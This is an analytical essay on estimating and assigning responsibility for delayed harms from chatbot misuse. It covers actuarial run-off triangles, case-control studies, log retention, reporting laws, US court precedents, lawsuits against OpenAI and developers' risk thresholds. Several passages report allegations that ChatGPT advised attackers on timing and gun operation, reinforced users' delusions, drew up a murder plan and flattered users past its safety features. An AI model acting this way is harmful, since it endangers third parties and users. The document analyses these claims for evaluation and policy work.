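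Insurers use "incurred but not reported" for accidents that have already happened, but in a count by date of output, some of the 10.5 missing harms in this example may still lie ahead. On the first of May, they would include the clerk's attack, even though the hospital's systems were still working. Some of the projects behind these harms may fail or be preventable, but the estimate already allows for this to the extent that similar projects failed in earlier quarters. To learn how much damage has already happened, analysts need another triangle, organized by date of harm.

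### When the estimate goes wrong

The chain ladder works only if reports from each quarter grow at about the same rate. *Bayesian Chain Ladder For Cumulative Run-Off Triangle Under Half-Normal Distribution Assumption* (2024) expresses this assumption as a single growth factor for each step, whatever the year of the accident. After two widely reported shootings, police may ask for a suspect's chats much sooner than they used to. If 60% of reports now arrive in the first quarter instead of 40%, the five reports from the third quarter imply a total of 8.3, but the method would still estimate 12.5 and exaggerate the danger of the newest model. Epidemiologists have met this problem too. *Nowcasting COVID‐19 deaths in England by age and region* describes a study of deaths in Brazil whose model let the pattern of delays change over time.

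A more basic problem is that the counts are small. The second growth factor comes from a single quarter, in which reports rose from 8 to 10. If they had stayed at 8, the estimated total would be 30 and the missing share 17%. If they had risen to 12, the total would be 45 and the missing share 36%. Even if both factors were exactly right, five early reports are compatible with an average between 1.6 and 11.7 (a 95% interval for a Poisson count). The third-quarter total could therefore be between 4 and 29, so the apparent fall of 17% may not be real.

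Counting deaths instead of attacks makes the estimate even less stable. If one of the early attacks in the latest quarter killed eight people, the method would multiply those deaths by 2.5 and predict 12 more. Analysts should estimate the number of attacks and the average damage per attack separately.

For very rare harms the method breaks down, because zero reports multiplied by any growth factor is still zero. A model that has been in use for a month would get a perfect score. Insurers have a remedy that the actuaries Ronald Bornhuetter and Ronald Ferguson published in 1972. It adds the reports received so far to the number that a prior forecast says are still to come:

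estimated total = reports so far + forecast total × share normally still unreported.

If evaluators expected 12 harms from the quarter and 60% of reports normally arrive later, the estimated total with no reports so far is 0 + 12 × 0.6 = 7.2. With five reports, the estimate is 12.2, close to the chain ladder's 12.5. The forecast matters less as the quarter ages, because after one more quarter only 20% of reports are normally missing. Forecasts made before release are therefore also useful after it, but a forecast that is too optimistic will make the early estimates too low as well.

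No such method can estimate delays longer than those in its data. *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing*, which adapts the insurers' triangle to epidemics, makes the triangle as wide as the longest delay in the observed data. The triangle above stops after two further quarters, so using it means assuming that no harm takes longer. If totals later grow by another 20%, the three quarters will have led to 45 harms, and 40% of them are missing from the count instead of 28%. Three quarters of data would barely cover a harm like the Tumbler Ridge attack, which came about eight months after OpenAI closed the first account.

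The estimate also covers only harms that investigators will eventually link to the model. If they never make the connection in half of all cases, the true total is 75.

### Coincidence and cause

A report that an attacker used a chatbot doesn't establish that the chatbot contributed to the attack. Chatbots probably have more than a billion weekly users, so many offenders will have used one for unrelated tasks such as homework or recipes. If offenders use chatbots as much as everyone else, and 40% of adults in a country use one in a given week, then about 40 of every 100 offenders will as well. If the figure was 10% a few years earlier, the share of offenders who use one has quadrupled, even if chatbots have had no effect on crime.

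Advocates can easily overlook what would have happened without AI. 100.7 WFLA's *AI Report* (2026) covers a report in which the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety claims that AI tools are making mass shootings worse and cites the Florida case. One case can show that an attacker asked a chatbot for information. To conclude that AI is making shootings worse, we would need to know how many would have happened, and how bad they would have been, without chatbots.

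Many of the suspect's questions in the Florida logs were about violence, so simple coincidence doesn't explain them. But a person who already intends to attack is likely to ask about it wherever he can. His intention might explain both the questions and the attack, so the answers may have made no difference. Mother Jones concedes that the logs do not fully show what led to the attack. OpenAI's point about public sources doesn't settle whether the answers mattered either, since the suspect might not have looked for the same facts elsewhere in time, or at all.

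Violent chats may also predict an attack without contributing to it. Suppose that one in 2,500 users whom a developer flags for violent content commits a serious attack within a year, compared with one in 10 million other adults. The flagged users would then be 4,000 times as likely to attack. That would be a strong reason to review their accounts, but those users might already have been dangerous before the chats.

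### Who belongs in the comparison group?

To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know about people who had similar chats and did not attack anyone. There may be many such people. Lawyers for the Tumbler Ridge families allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*. If that is true, researchers could look for a comparison group among the other accounts.

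Among flagged users, researchers could compare those who got an answer with those who were refused. This works only if the two groups are otherwise similar, and they probably aren't if the model refuses the most alarming requests. It would be fairer to compare users who asked just before a change in safeguards with those who asked just after, since their intentions were probably similar. Some refused users will have gone to another provider, so either comparison would measure the effect of one company's help rather than of chatbots in general.

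Such a study could work for fraud but not for mass shootings. If one in 2,500 flagged users attacks someone after getting an answer and refusals halve that rate, researchers would need almost 120,000 flagged users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to follow everyone for at least as long as the lag.

When an outcome is this rare, epidemiologists usually start from the people it happened to and look back, in what they call a *case-control study*. Suppose that 60 of 100 attackers had asked a chatbot practical questions about violence, compared with 45 of 100 similar people who did not attack. The odds ratio is

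(60/40) / (45/55) = 1.83.

For rare outcomes, this is approximately how many times as likely an attack is among people who use a chatbot in this way. If the groups differ in no other relevant respect, the share of attacks by such users that would not have happened without the chatbot is

(1.83 − 1) / 1.83 = 45%,

or 27 of the 60. With only 100 people in each group, the 95% interval for this share runs from 4% to 69%. The study also could not show which 27 attacks these were. It would count only attacks that the chatbot added, not attacks that it merely brought forward or made worse.

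The result depends mainly on who the "similar people" are. Almost any attacker will have asked more questions about violence than the general public. A better comparison group would be people whom police or schools had assessed as a threat but who did not attack. Even in that group, some will have had weaker intentions than the attackers, so the 45% would probably be too high.

An estimate like this could also correct the triangle's total. If its 27 reports were simply cases in which an offender had asked the model practical questions beforehand, a share of 45% would reduce the estimated total from 37.5 to about 17. Publishing only one of the two corrections could be misleading, because correcting for late reports raises the count while correcting for coincidence lowers it.

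### Logs and how long to keep them

For these comparisons, researchers would need both sides of each conversation, with dates, the model version, and a record of any refusal or warning. They would also need to link accounts that belong to the same person. OpenAI found the second Tumbler Ridge account only after it knew the attacker's name, but police will not publish the names of people in the comparison group.

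Access to chat logs now depends largely on the authorities and companies involved. In Florida, prosecutors released the suspect's messages. Weichel reports that British Columbia asked OpenAI for the attacker's chats and the company refused. Researchers who rely on what becomes public will see the logs of a few notorious attackers and none from people who asked similar questions and then gave up. Even one person's logs take a long time to study. The Florida logs would fill about ten books, according to Mother Jones, and ChatGPT wrote most of the text.

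Developers also have to keep the logs long enough. If L is the lag, D the reporting delay and R the period for which a developer keeps chats, investigators can trace a harm only if

L + D ≤ R.

When Florida's attorney general opened his investigation in April 2026, the oldest messages were about 25 months old. OpenAI had identified the account a year earlier, so the authorities did not depend on a late search. The clerk's case is harder because nobody suspects him at first. If investigators identify him in December, his first chats will be nine months old, and a developer that deletes everything after six months will no longer be able to say what its model told him in them.

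Short retention can also distort the triangle. If developers delete chats after six months, investigators cannot link any later harm to an output. The count will stop growing at that point, and an analyst could conclude that all harms appear within six months.

Keeping every conversation for years would solve the problem but greatly reduce users' privacy. O'Leary's letter refers to hundreds of millions of users, and almost none of them will ever hurt anyone. A reasonable compromise would be to keep conversations from flagged accounts and a small random sample of the rest for two or three years, and to require a court order or an independent committee's approval for access. The random sample would show how ordinary users behave, but it would contain hardly any of the attackers the automated system had missed, so investigators would still have no records for most of those cases.

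### Reporting duties in California and the EU

Two laws now require developers of the most capable models to report some harms. One of them, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Under it, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

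For misuse, the act counts harm only if it comes from what it calls a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of the ways the act lists, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon. Neither shooting would qualify, because advice about a shooting is not on the list. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people and injured 27, which is also below the casualty threshold. The clerk's attack on the hospital probably wouldn't qualify either, because he carried it out himself and injured only several patients.

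The EU's AI Act has a much lower bar. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, must report serious incidents without undue delay. A single death can be enough if an AI system led to it "directly or indirectly". The Act sets no threshold for how much a chatbot must have contributed to a death its user caused. One provider might report every killing by someone who had asked its model a relevant question, while another might report none. Their totals would then depend as much on how they interpreted the law as on how dangerous their models were.

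A voluntary EU code of practice makes the duty more specific. It gives companies 10 days to file an initial report after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also asks them to keep the information they gather about a known incident for at least five years, but this does not require them to keep the chats of users who are not yet under suspicion.

Under both the California act and the EU code, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's involvement. The deadlines can therefore shorten only the last part of the reporting delay. In the Tumbler Ridge case that part was already short, because OpenAI says it contacted the police on its own initiative after hearing of the attack. In a case like the clerk's, the developer may learn nothing for a year and still report on time, and if it never learns of the attack,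 it has nothing to report. That gives a developer some reason not to look hard for incidents, unless regulators also require it to search its logs when police name a suspect.

### Threat reports and public databases

Developers also publish reports on misuse they have detected, such as Anthropic's September 2026 report on biological research. These reports can describe months of chats that no outsider could see, and they often cover projects that have not yet caused harm. But the company chooses which cases to publish, and although it can report how many accounts it closed, it usually doesn't know how many of their owners carried on elsewhere. A rise in the number of cases could mean more misuse or better detection.

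Public databases draw mainly on news coverage, so they are more likely to include a school shooting than the theft of somebody's savings. Their categories can also obscure whether a model's advice contributed to the harm, which is what an evaluator wants to know. The AI Incident Database files O'Leary's *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon* (2026) under Incident 1375, whose headline is about OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the police. Someone searching for attacks in which a model's advice helped might miss this entry, and someone counting every entry that involves violence would include it without knowing whether the advice made any difference.

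Two incomplete lists can still be useful together, because their overlap gives a rough idea of how many cases both have missed. Suppose that a public database contains 30 cases of AI-assisted fraud, that developers' reports contain 20, and that six cases appear in both. The developers have then found 6/30, or a fifth, of the cases in the database. If they find a fifth of all cases, the total is

30 × 20 / 6 = 100,

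and 56 cases are on neither list. Ecologists use this method, *capture-recapture*, to count animals. It assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other. Large frauds probably attract both journalists and developers' investigators, which would make the overlap too big and the estimate of 100 too low.

Researchers can measure the overlap between developers' reports and databases only if they can tell when two entries describe the same case. Developers' reports usually leave out names and exact dates to protect privacy, and California's regulator will publish only anonymised summaries. If developers and databases gave each case a shared confidential number, researchers could match entries without learning who the users were. Each entry could also include the dates of the first and last relevant exchanges, the harm and the report, which researchers need to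 apply the insurers' method.

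## How have courts treated harm that follows long after a text or a chat?

If investigators trace an attack to a conversation with a chatbot, the victims can sue the developer. Most such suits are recent, and their outcomes are uncertain. But US courts have been deciding similar cases about books and magazines for decades. In those cases, they have directly addressed delay, the publisher's intent, and the reader's choice to act.

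### Advocacy and imminence

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much speech that may lead to harm. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction for advocating violence. It held that a state may forbid advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the speaker is trying to bring about "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. Four years later, in *Hess v. Indiana*, the court applied this test to an antiwar protester who had shouted that the crowd would take the street later. The court said he was at worst calling for lawbreaking "at some indefinite future time", which the state could not punish.

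An evaluator who borrowed this test would ignore almost all delayed harm. The test excludes later harm because a delay gives other people a chance to answer the speaker, not because later harm is less serious. As the appeals judge Alvin Rubin explains in *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine, Inc* (1987), constitutional protection of speech relies on good ideas to drive out bad ones, which takes time. This reasoning does not apply to technical help, because the model's instructions would still work even if a friend argued the clerk out of his grievance before June.

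*Herceg* also shows that imminence and lag are different. A 14-year-old boy died after copying a dangerous practice he had read about in a magazine, and a jury awarded his mother and a friend $182,000. The appeals court accepted that he had read the article immediately before he died, so there was almost no lag, but it still ruled against the plaintiffs. The article warned readers of the danger at least ten times, and Rubin concluded that it did not even advocate the practice, let alone incite anyone to try it. He also rejected negligence as a basis for liability under the incitement theory, because the same reasoning could support a lawsuit over an article about hang-gliding.

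Rubin doubted that the incitement test suits printed texts, because it grew out of worries about crowds. He quoted John Stuart Mill, who thought people should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone who says it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. A chatbot differs from both of Mill's cases because it replies in private to one person, sometimes minutes before an attack and sometimes a year before. If it encouraged violence just before the attack, a plaintiff could at least argue that the danger was imminent. Encouragement from a year earlier would almost certainly fail the test, even if it had done more to form the attacker's intention.

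### Instructions and intention

Courts have been much less concerned about delay when the text contains instructions. In March 1993 a hired killer murdered three people in Maryland with the help of a manual on contract killing. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc*, the trial judge lists the dates both sides agreed on (Williams, 1996). Paladin published the book in 1983 and had sold about 13,000 copies. The killer ordered his in January 1992, so the murders came about ten years after publication and 13 months after the purchase. Paladin knew nothing about his plans.

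Williams dismissed the families' suit, reasoning that the book taught murder without inciting anyone to commit it. The appeals court reversed his decision the following year. Luttig (1997), writing for the court in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.*, held that the families could sue Paladin for *aiding and abetting*, which means helping or encouraging someone to commit a wrong. In his view, the imminence requirement applies when the state restricts advocacy as such, but it does not protect someone who deliberately supplies the means of committing a crime. He cited earlier decisions against a man who sold instructions for making illegal drugs by mail and speakers who taught audiences how to file false tax returns.

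One of the tax decisions he quotes does mention time, denying protection to words "so close in time and purpose" to a crime that they become part of it. Yet a gap of 13 months did not stop the suit against Paladin, so closeness in purpose seems to have mattered far more than closeness in time.

Paladin's purpose was unusually clear. For the purposes of its motion to dismiss the case early, the company had agreed that it intended criminals to use the book to plan murders "upon receipt" and had assisted this particular killer. Luttig thought a jury could have inferred the intention anyway from the book's stated purpose, its promotion of murder, Paladin's marketing, and the lack of any other plausible use. But he accepted that the First Amendment may rule out liability where a publisher merely foresaw, or even knew, that somebody might misuse the information. He expected suits over news reports,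 films and ordinary instruction manuals to fail for that reason.

This is a serious obstacle to applying *Rice* to AI. A developer that has hundreds of millions of users and trains its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests looks very unlike Paladin, which has much more in common with a developer that removed a model's safeguards and advertised it to criminals.

The killer's own choice did not protect Paladin either. Aiding and abetting always involves another person's decision to commit the wrong, so that decision cannot be a complete defence. Luttig also thought the book strengthened the reader's resolve. It addresses him as "you" and tries to answer each doubt he might have, in such detail that "it is as if the instructor were literally present". A book's instructor is present only figuratively, whereas a chatbot can actually respond to a user's doubts. But it can also reinforce those doubts,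 which the manual did not do, so the comparison doesn't always favour the plaintiff.

No jury decided whether Paladin was liable. The Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and Paladin's insurer later chose to settle. *Rice* is therefore good evidence that a long delay need not end a case before trial, but weaker evidence that a plaintiff would win at trial. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *Publisher of 'hit man' manual settles lawsuit*, adds that the settlement did not affect copies already in circulation and that the text was soon on at least one independent website.

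### Foreseeability and proximate cause

Plaintiffs who cannot show that a defendant meant to help usually claim *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care. They have to show that the harm would not have happened without this failure, and that the failure was a *proximate cause* of the harm, meaning that the connection is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. Proximate cause has no maximum number of days between the failure and the harm. Courts mostly ask whether a reasonable person could have foreseen this kind of harm. A long gap can matter indirectly, because it leaves more room for other causes.

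A later crime sometimes breaks the legal connection between the defendant's conduct and the harm, much as in the philosophical argument about intervening choices. It generally does not if the defendant's conduct was careless because it created the risk of that crime. A hotel that leaves the lock on a guest's door broken can't avoid liability by arguing that a burglar chose to walk in. Developers build safeguards because they expect some users to attempt crimes, so the same principle could apply to AI misuse.

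The Supreme Court of California applied similar reasoning to speech in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A radio station had offered prize money to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to find him caused a fatal accident. The teenagers had chosen to speed, but the court upheld the verdict against the station. The judges in *Herceg* and in a later case about a mushroom guide declined to extend this decision to printed works. The station had kept up the excitement with live reports of the disc jockey's location, so it played a continuing part in the accident. A chatbot that helps someone throughout a project also plays a continuing part, although its answers may be intended to slow that person down.

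A publisher is not liable just because it could foresee some possibility of crime. In *Eimann v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine, Inc* (Davis, 1989), a jury awarded $9.4 million to the family of a woman whose husband had hired her killer through a classified advertisement in the magazine. The appeals court overturned the award because the advertisement was ambiguous, and the judges thought a magazine could avoid such suits only by rejecting every advertisement that might conceal an offer to commit a crime.

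Lawyers often express this kind of weighing with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. The right-hand side is expected harm, and it contains no term for lag. In the earlier example of 100 people like the clerk, a model added $20 million of expected damage a year. Suppose a safeguard would prevent half of that. A developer that could install it for $2 million a year would be careless not to, whether the attacks come two hours or two months after the last chat. The burden has to include the cost to lawful users whose questions the safeguard wrongly blocks, which may be much larger than the cost of the software.

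Courts and evaluators ask nearly the same question here, but courts ask it only after somebody has been hurt. A developer's own misuse evaluation could therefore help a plaintiff prove that the developer foresaw the harm. This gives the developer a reason to test less or write less down, but doing so would be risky because plaintiffs can also sue over inadequate testing.

### When is a text a product?

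US law also has *strict product liability*, under which a company that sells a defective product can be liable for the injuries it causes even if the company took every possible care. Two mushroom collectors brought such a claim after a reference book led them to eat a poisonous species and both needed liver transplants. Sneed (1991), in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, ruled against them. He reasoned that the ideas in a book are not a product, though its paper and binding may be, and that the threat of liability without fault could discourage people from sharing ideas. He also held that a publisher has no duty to check whether a book is accurate. His reasoning did not rely on the delay between reading and eating or on the collectors' decision to trust the book.

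Sneed explained the limits of this rule by comparing the book with aeronautical charts. Other courts had treated such charts as products because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. He said the mushroom book was more like a book about how to use a compass. He suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might, like the charts, count as a product.

A chatbot resembles both, because its answers consist of words but it is also software that a company designs, tests and changes. Comparing an AI developer to a publisher leaves out much of what the developer does. Putnam had neither written nor edited the mushroom book, whereas an AI developer trains the model that produces the answers.

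In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of use. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared to decide at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment. She allowed product liability claims about defects in the app's design, as distinct from the ideas expressed in the conversations. Because this was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, it did not establish that the app was defective or had caused the death. The case also concerned harm to a user, not misuse against other people.

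Conway's distinction changes what a plaintiff has to criticise. To prove a *design defect*, plaintiffs in many US states have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk at an acceptable cost. They can point to a model that agrees with users too readily, a system that fails to connect warning signs across conversations, or an account ban that a user can evade within minutes. The product could be defective even if each answer were harmless. Exchanges from a year before an attack, which a defendant could dismiss as too remote in an incitement case, then become evidence of how the product behaved over time.

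European law draws a similar line between information and products. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper containing wrong health advice was not a defective product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, includes software and AI systems but still excludes mere information. Under the directive, a manufacturer does not escape liability just because a third party, such as someone misusing the product, also contributed to the damage. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, so these deadlines would not exclude a harm that came two months after a chat. Such deadlines exist mainly because evidence is lost over time and companies need to know when their liability ends.

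### The claims against OpenAI

The widow of a man killed at Florida State University sued OpenAI and the accused gunman in May 2026. SFist reports that she accuses the company of releasing a defective product without adequately warning the public. Her lawyers say ChatGPT gave advice about when and where to attack, reinforced the suspect's delusions, and failed to flag or interrupt conversations about mass shootings. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT played a role in the attack and repeats that the chatbot's answers were factual and publicly available.

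According to The Decoder's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation*, the plaintiffs reply that ChatGPT is a product that actively shapes conversations. They also allege inadequate safety testing and careless handling of GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users.

In effect, OpenAI is comparing ChatGPT to the mushroom guide, and the plaintiffs are comparing it to the compass. If the case is about the facts ChatGPT provided, OpenAI can rely on decisions like *Winter* and argue that the suspect could have found those facts elsewhere. The second argument is much weaker against a claim that ChatGPT failed to react to months of alarming messages, because no website contains a response to those messages. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that a different response would have prevented the attack. That will be harder because ChatGPT repeatedly suggested crisis lines,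 and the suspect apparently saw some of those suggestions and carried on.

Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, reports that teachers and students who survived the Tumbler Ridge shooting filed 30 suits, in addition to seven that families had filed in April. The survivors accuse OpenAI of giving the attacker "substantial assistance and encouragement" and of failing to alert the police. The first accusation is an aiding-and-abetting claim, as in *Rice*, but the two companies' knowledge and intent were almost opposite. Paladin intended to help murderers but had never heard of the one in *Rice*. OpenAI had identified a dangerous account, and nothing suggests that it wanted anyone to commit a murder.

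The aiding-and-abetting claims may therefore depend on whether knowledge can take the place of purpose. Luttig notes that in ordinary civil cases it can be enough that the crime was a natural consequence of the defendant's act, but that the First Amendment may require more when the help consists of words. The claim about the police avoids some of this difficulty because it concerns what OpenAI's employees did with a warning. On that claim, OpenAI can argue that the danger was not yet imminent, since the attack came eight months after the ban, while the plaintiffs can argue that the police would have had that time to act.

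In October 2026, eight states joined the litigation with a suit over ChatGPT's design. *ChatGPT Accused of 'Coaching' Children to Harm Themselves in New Lawsuit* (Cassie S, 2026), an article on the celebrity news site RadarOnline, lists them as West Virginia, Arizona, Arkansas, Iowa, Idaho, Kansas, Montana and Nebraska. Arizona's attorney general says the complaint alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximise compulsive use among minors, and that a trained tendency to agree with users overwhelms its safety features. Most of the claims concern harm to young users themselves, although Iowa's attorney general also claims that ChatGPT has aided and abetted mass shooters.

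These allegations concern habits that develop over many conversations, so a court could not assess them from one answer. A North Carolina suit likewise alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a "personalized plan" to murder him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

| Case | Main claims | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Defective design, negligence | Judge let most claims proceed in May 2025; the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
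| Florida State University | Defective product, failure to warn | Newly filed in May 2026 |
| Tumbler Ridge (37 suits) | Aiding and abetting, failure to alert police | Pending in September 2026 |
| Eight states | Manipulative design aimed at minors | Newly filed in October 2026 |

### What evaluators can borrow from the law

Two of the courts' practices suit evaluators well. Courts do not use a fixed cut-off of hours or days to decide whether instructions contributed to a crime, and in design claims they consider the whole course of use. The imminence test is a bad model for a risk estimate because it exists to protect political argument from the state, and an evaluator who finds that a text raises the chance of an attack isn't punishing anyone for writing it.

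Design claims also suggest comparing the chatbot with a safer version of itself, which uplift trials usually don't do. Suppose that among 100 people like the clerk, one would succeed without a chatbot, three would succeed with the chatbot as it is, and two would succeed if it had a safeguard that the developer could reasonably have installed. An uplift trial would measure two additional attacks, while a lawsuit over the design would be about the one attack that the safeguard would have prevented. A developer needs the first figure to decide whether to release the chatbot at all and the second to decide whether to install the safeguard.

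Evaluators should not copy the law's standard of proof. In a US civil case, the plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the harm. If the only evidence is that a chatbot multiplies the risk of an attack by R, the probability that a particular attack would not have happened without it is (R − 1)/R, under the assumptions of the case-control example. This exceeds one half only if R is greater than 2. In that example R was 1.83 and the probability was 45%, so on the statistics alone the victims of all 60 attacks would lose, even though 27 of the attacks would not have happened without the chatbot. If R were 2.2, the victims of all 60 could win, including those of the roughly 27 attacks that would have happened anyway.

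Real plaintiffs can use the chats and other evidence about the attacker as well as a ratio. But a court must decide for or against each defendant, while an evaluator can report a 45% share as 45%. If an evaluator counted only attacks for which a developer had lost in court, the count would leave out every harm that the law excuses for reasons other than causation. In *Herceg*, the magazine won because the Constitution protected the article, and the judges did not need to find that the article had made no difference to the boy's death.

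The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of harm. Dupré counts more than 50 suits over harm linked to ChatGPT, but 37 of them are about one attack, at Tumbler Ridge. The clerk's attack on the hospital would add no suits to that count until somebody found the chats.

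## How do developers' thresholds and new laws treat harm that has not happened yet?

Developers must decide whether to release a model before anyone can misuse it, so large AI companies publish frameworks that describe which model abilities would lead them to add safeguards or stop work on the model. California requires such a framework by law, New York will do so from January 2027, and the EU asks for one in its code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models.

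### Thresholds on what a model can do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company tracks this risk in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards before release. It reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat, and the safeguards must then apply during development too.

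A model can cross these thresholds before anyone has used it in an attack. OpenAI notes that it may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity because, with the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI based this on evaluations, after an earlier assessment that the model might be that capable. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the new laws, OpenAI has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

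OpenAI bases its threshold on capability, so it counts possible harm before anyone uses the model, however long that harm would take to occur. But a capability threshold leaves out much of what determines expected harm, such as how many people would try to cause it and how many would give up.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set thresholds on capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, distinguishes between giving people with basic technical training significant help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and helping with new weapons that could do far more damage. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to an estimate of expected harm, because a model reaches a critical level for biological or cyber misuse if its help would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anyone applying that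 definition has to consider how many attackers would persist until the end of a project.

### A threshold without a deadline

None of the three companies' misuse thresholds sets a period within which the harm must occur. This makes sense for delayed harm, because an attack a year after the last chat counts as much as one on the same evening. But it leaves open how long evaluators should give the attacker.

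A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The project described earlier took 6 months with a model and 18 months with books and search. A novice who has a year can finish only with the model, so the model seems to have crossed the threshold. A novice who has two years and never gives up finishes either way, so one could argue that the model enabled nothing. If people give up at the rate assumed earlier, five times as many finish with the model as without it. The threshold should therefore come with an assumption about the attacker's time and persistence.

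OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track require that the harm be "immediately felt" once the outcome occurs, or impossible to remedy in practice. "Immediately" means soon after the outcome, not soon after the model's answer, so an epidemic that began a year after the last chat would still qualify. A slow loss of trust in elections after years of manipulative messages might not qualify, because people would feel the harm only gradually.

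OpenAI does not track persuasion under its Preparedness Framework. In its Frontier Governance Framework, it calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, which concerns changes in a person's beliefs and behaviour over the course of their interactions with a model. A series of interactions is a better unit than a single reply for assessing harm that builds up over months.

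### What the laws count

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. Because the act covers risk, a developer's duties begin before any harm occurs. Large developers must publish a framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

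When OpenAI applies the act, it gives the first figure as more than 50 "fatalities", although the act also counts serious injuries. An attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the act's figure but not OpenAI's. However, OpenAI presents its figures only as examples of what it covers.

The words "single incident" can exclude harm that many people do at different times. Suppose 300 people each use a model to attack a different hospital, and each attack causes $10 million in damage. The total is $3 billion, but no single attack comes close to $1 billion. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a much higher threshold, but its definition of severe harm does not require the harm to come from a single incident, and the company explicitly says it is concerned about the volume of cyberattacks.

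The California act's definition covers expert-level help with a weapon, even if the person acts on that help much later. For cyberattacks, the model must act without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that someone spends months planning and carrying out on a model's advice falls outside that part of the definition, however great the damage.

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Under that version, a developer would have been responsible for harm that someone else chose to cause only if the developer had been a substantial factor in the harm, could have foreseen the person's conduct as a probable consequence, and could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. This rule was workable for delayed misuse because it covered harm that depended on another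 person's later choice and set no time limit. The governor then negotiated amendments, and the final act largely follows California's definition.

The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU's market, public health, safety or society, and "can be propagated at scale". It sets no minimum number of deaths. The code of practice applies this definition to four areas, which OpenAI has adopted in its own framework. For weapons, the risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" at any stage from design to use. For cyberattacks, it also includes lowering those barriers, so an attack by a human who gets advice from a model counts, which it does not in California.

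The EU code's considerations for identifying other systemic risks include whether the harm could arrive faster than people can respond and whether they could reverse it. The code therefore makes slow harm look less urgent but does not exclude it.

| Text | Size of harm | How the model contributes to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Meaningful help for novices beyond the tools of 2021 (biology, High) |
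| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Catastrophic damage | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | "Severe scale" | Help that adds expected harm |
| California | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, in one incident | Expert-level help with weapons, or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight |
| New York, final act | Largely as in California | Largely as in California |
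| EU | No fixed number | Enabling attacks, for example by lowering barriers |

### Public facts put together for one user

California's law excludes risks from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). This exclusion is reasonable when a model only repeats an encyclopaedia article.

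The exemption is less clear for a chatbot that gathers public facts for one person. Suppose a project requires 40 facts, each on a different website. The model finds them, puts them in order and leaves out whatever does not fit the user's equipment. The exemption covers the whole answer if we consider each fact separately, but if we consider the answer as a whole, it applies only if some other source contains a similar plan. The second reading seems better because the act refers to the form of the information as well as its content.

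Small gains in the chance of finding each fact in time also multiply, as with the ten obstacles earlier. If a model raises that chance from 95% to 99%, and the chances are independent, the chance of finding all 40 facts in time rises from 13% to 67%. An evaluator who checked the facts separately would conclude that the model had revealed almost nothing new.

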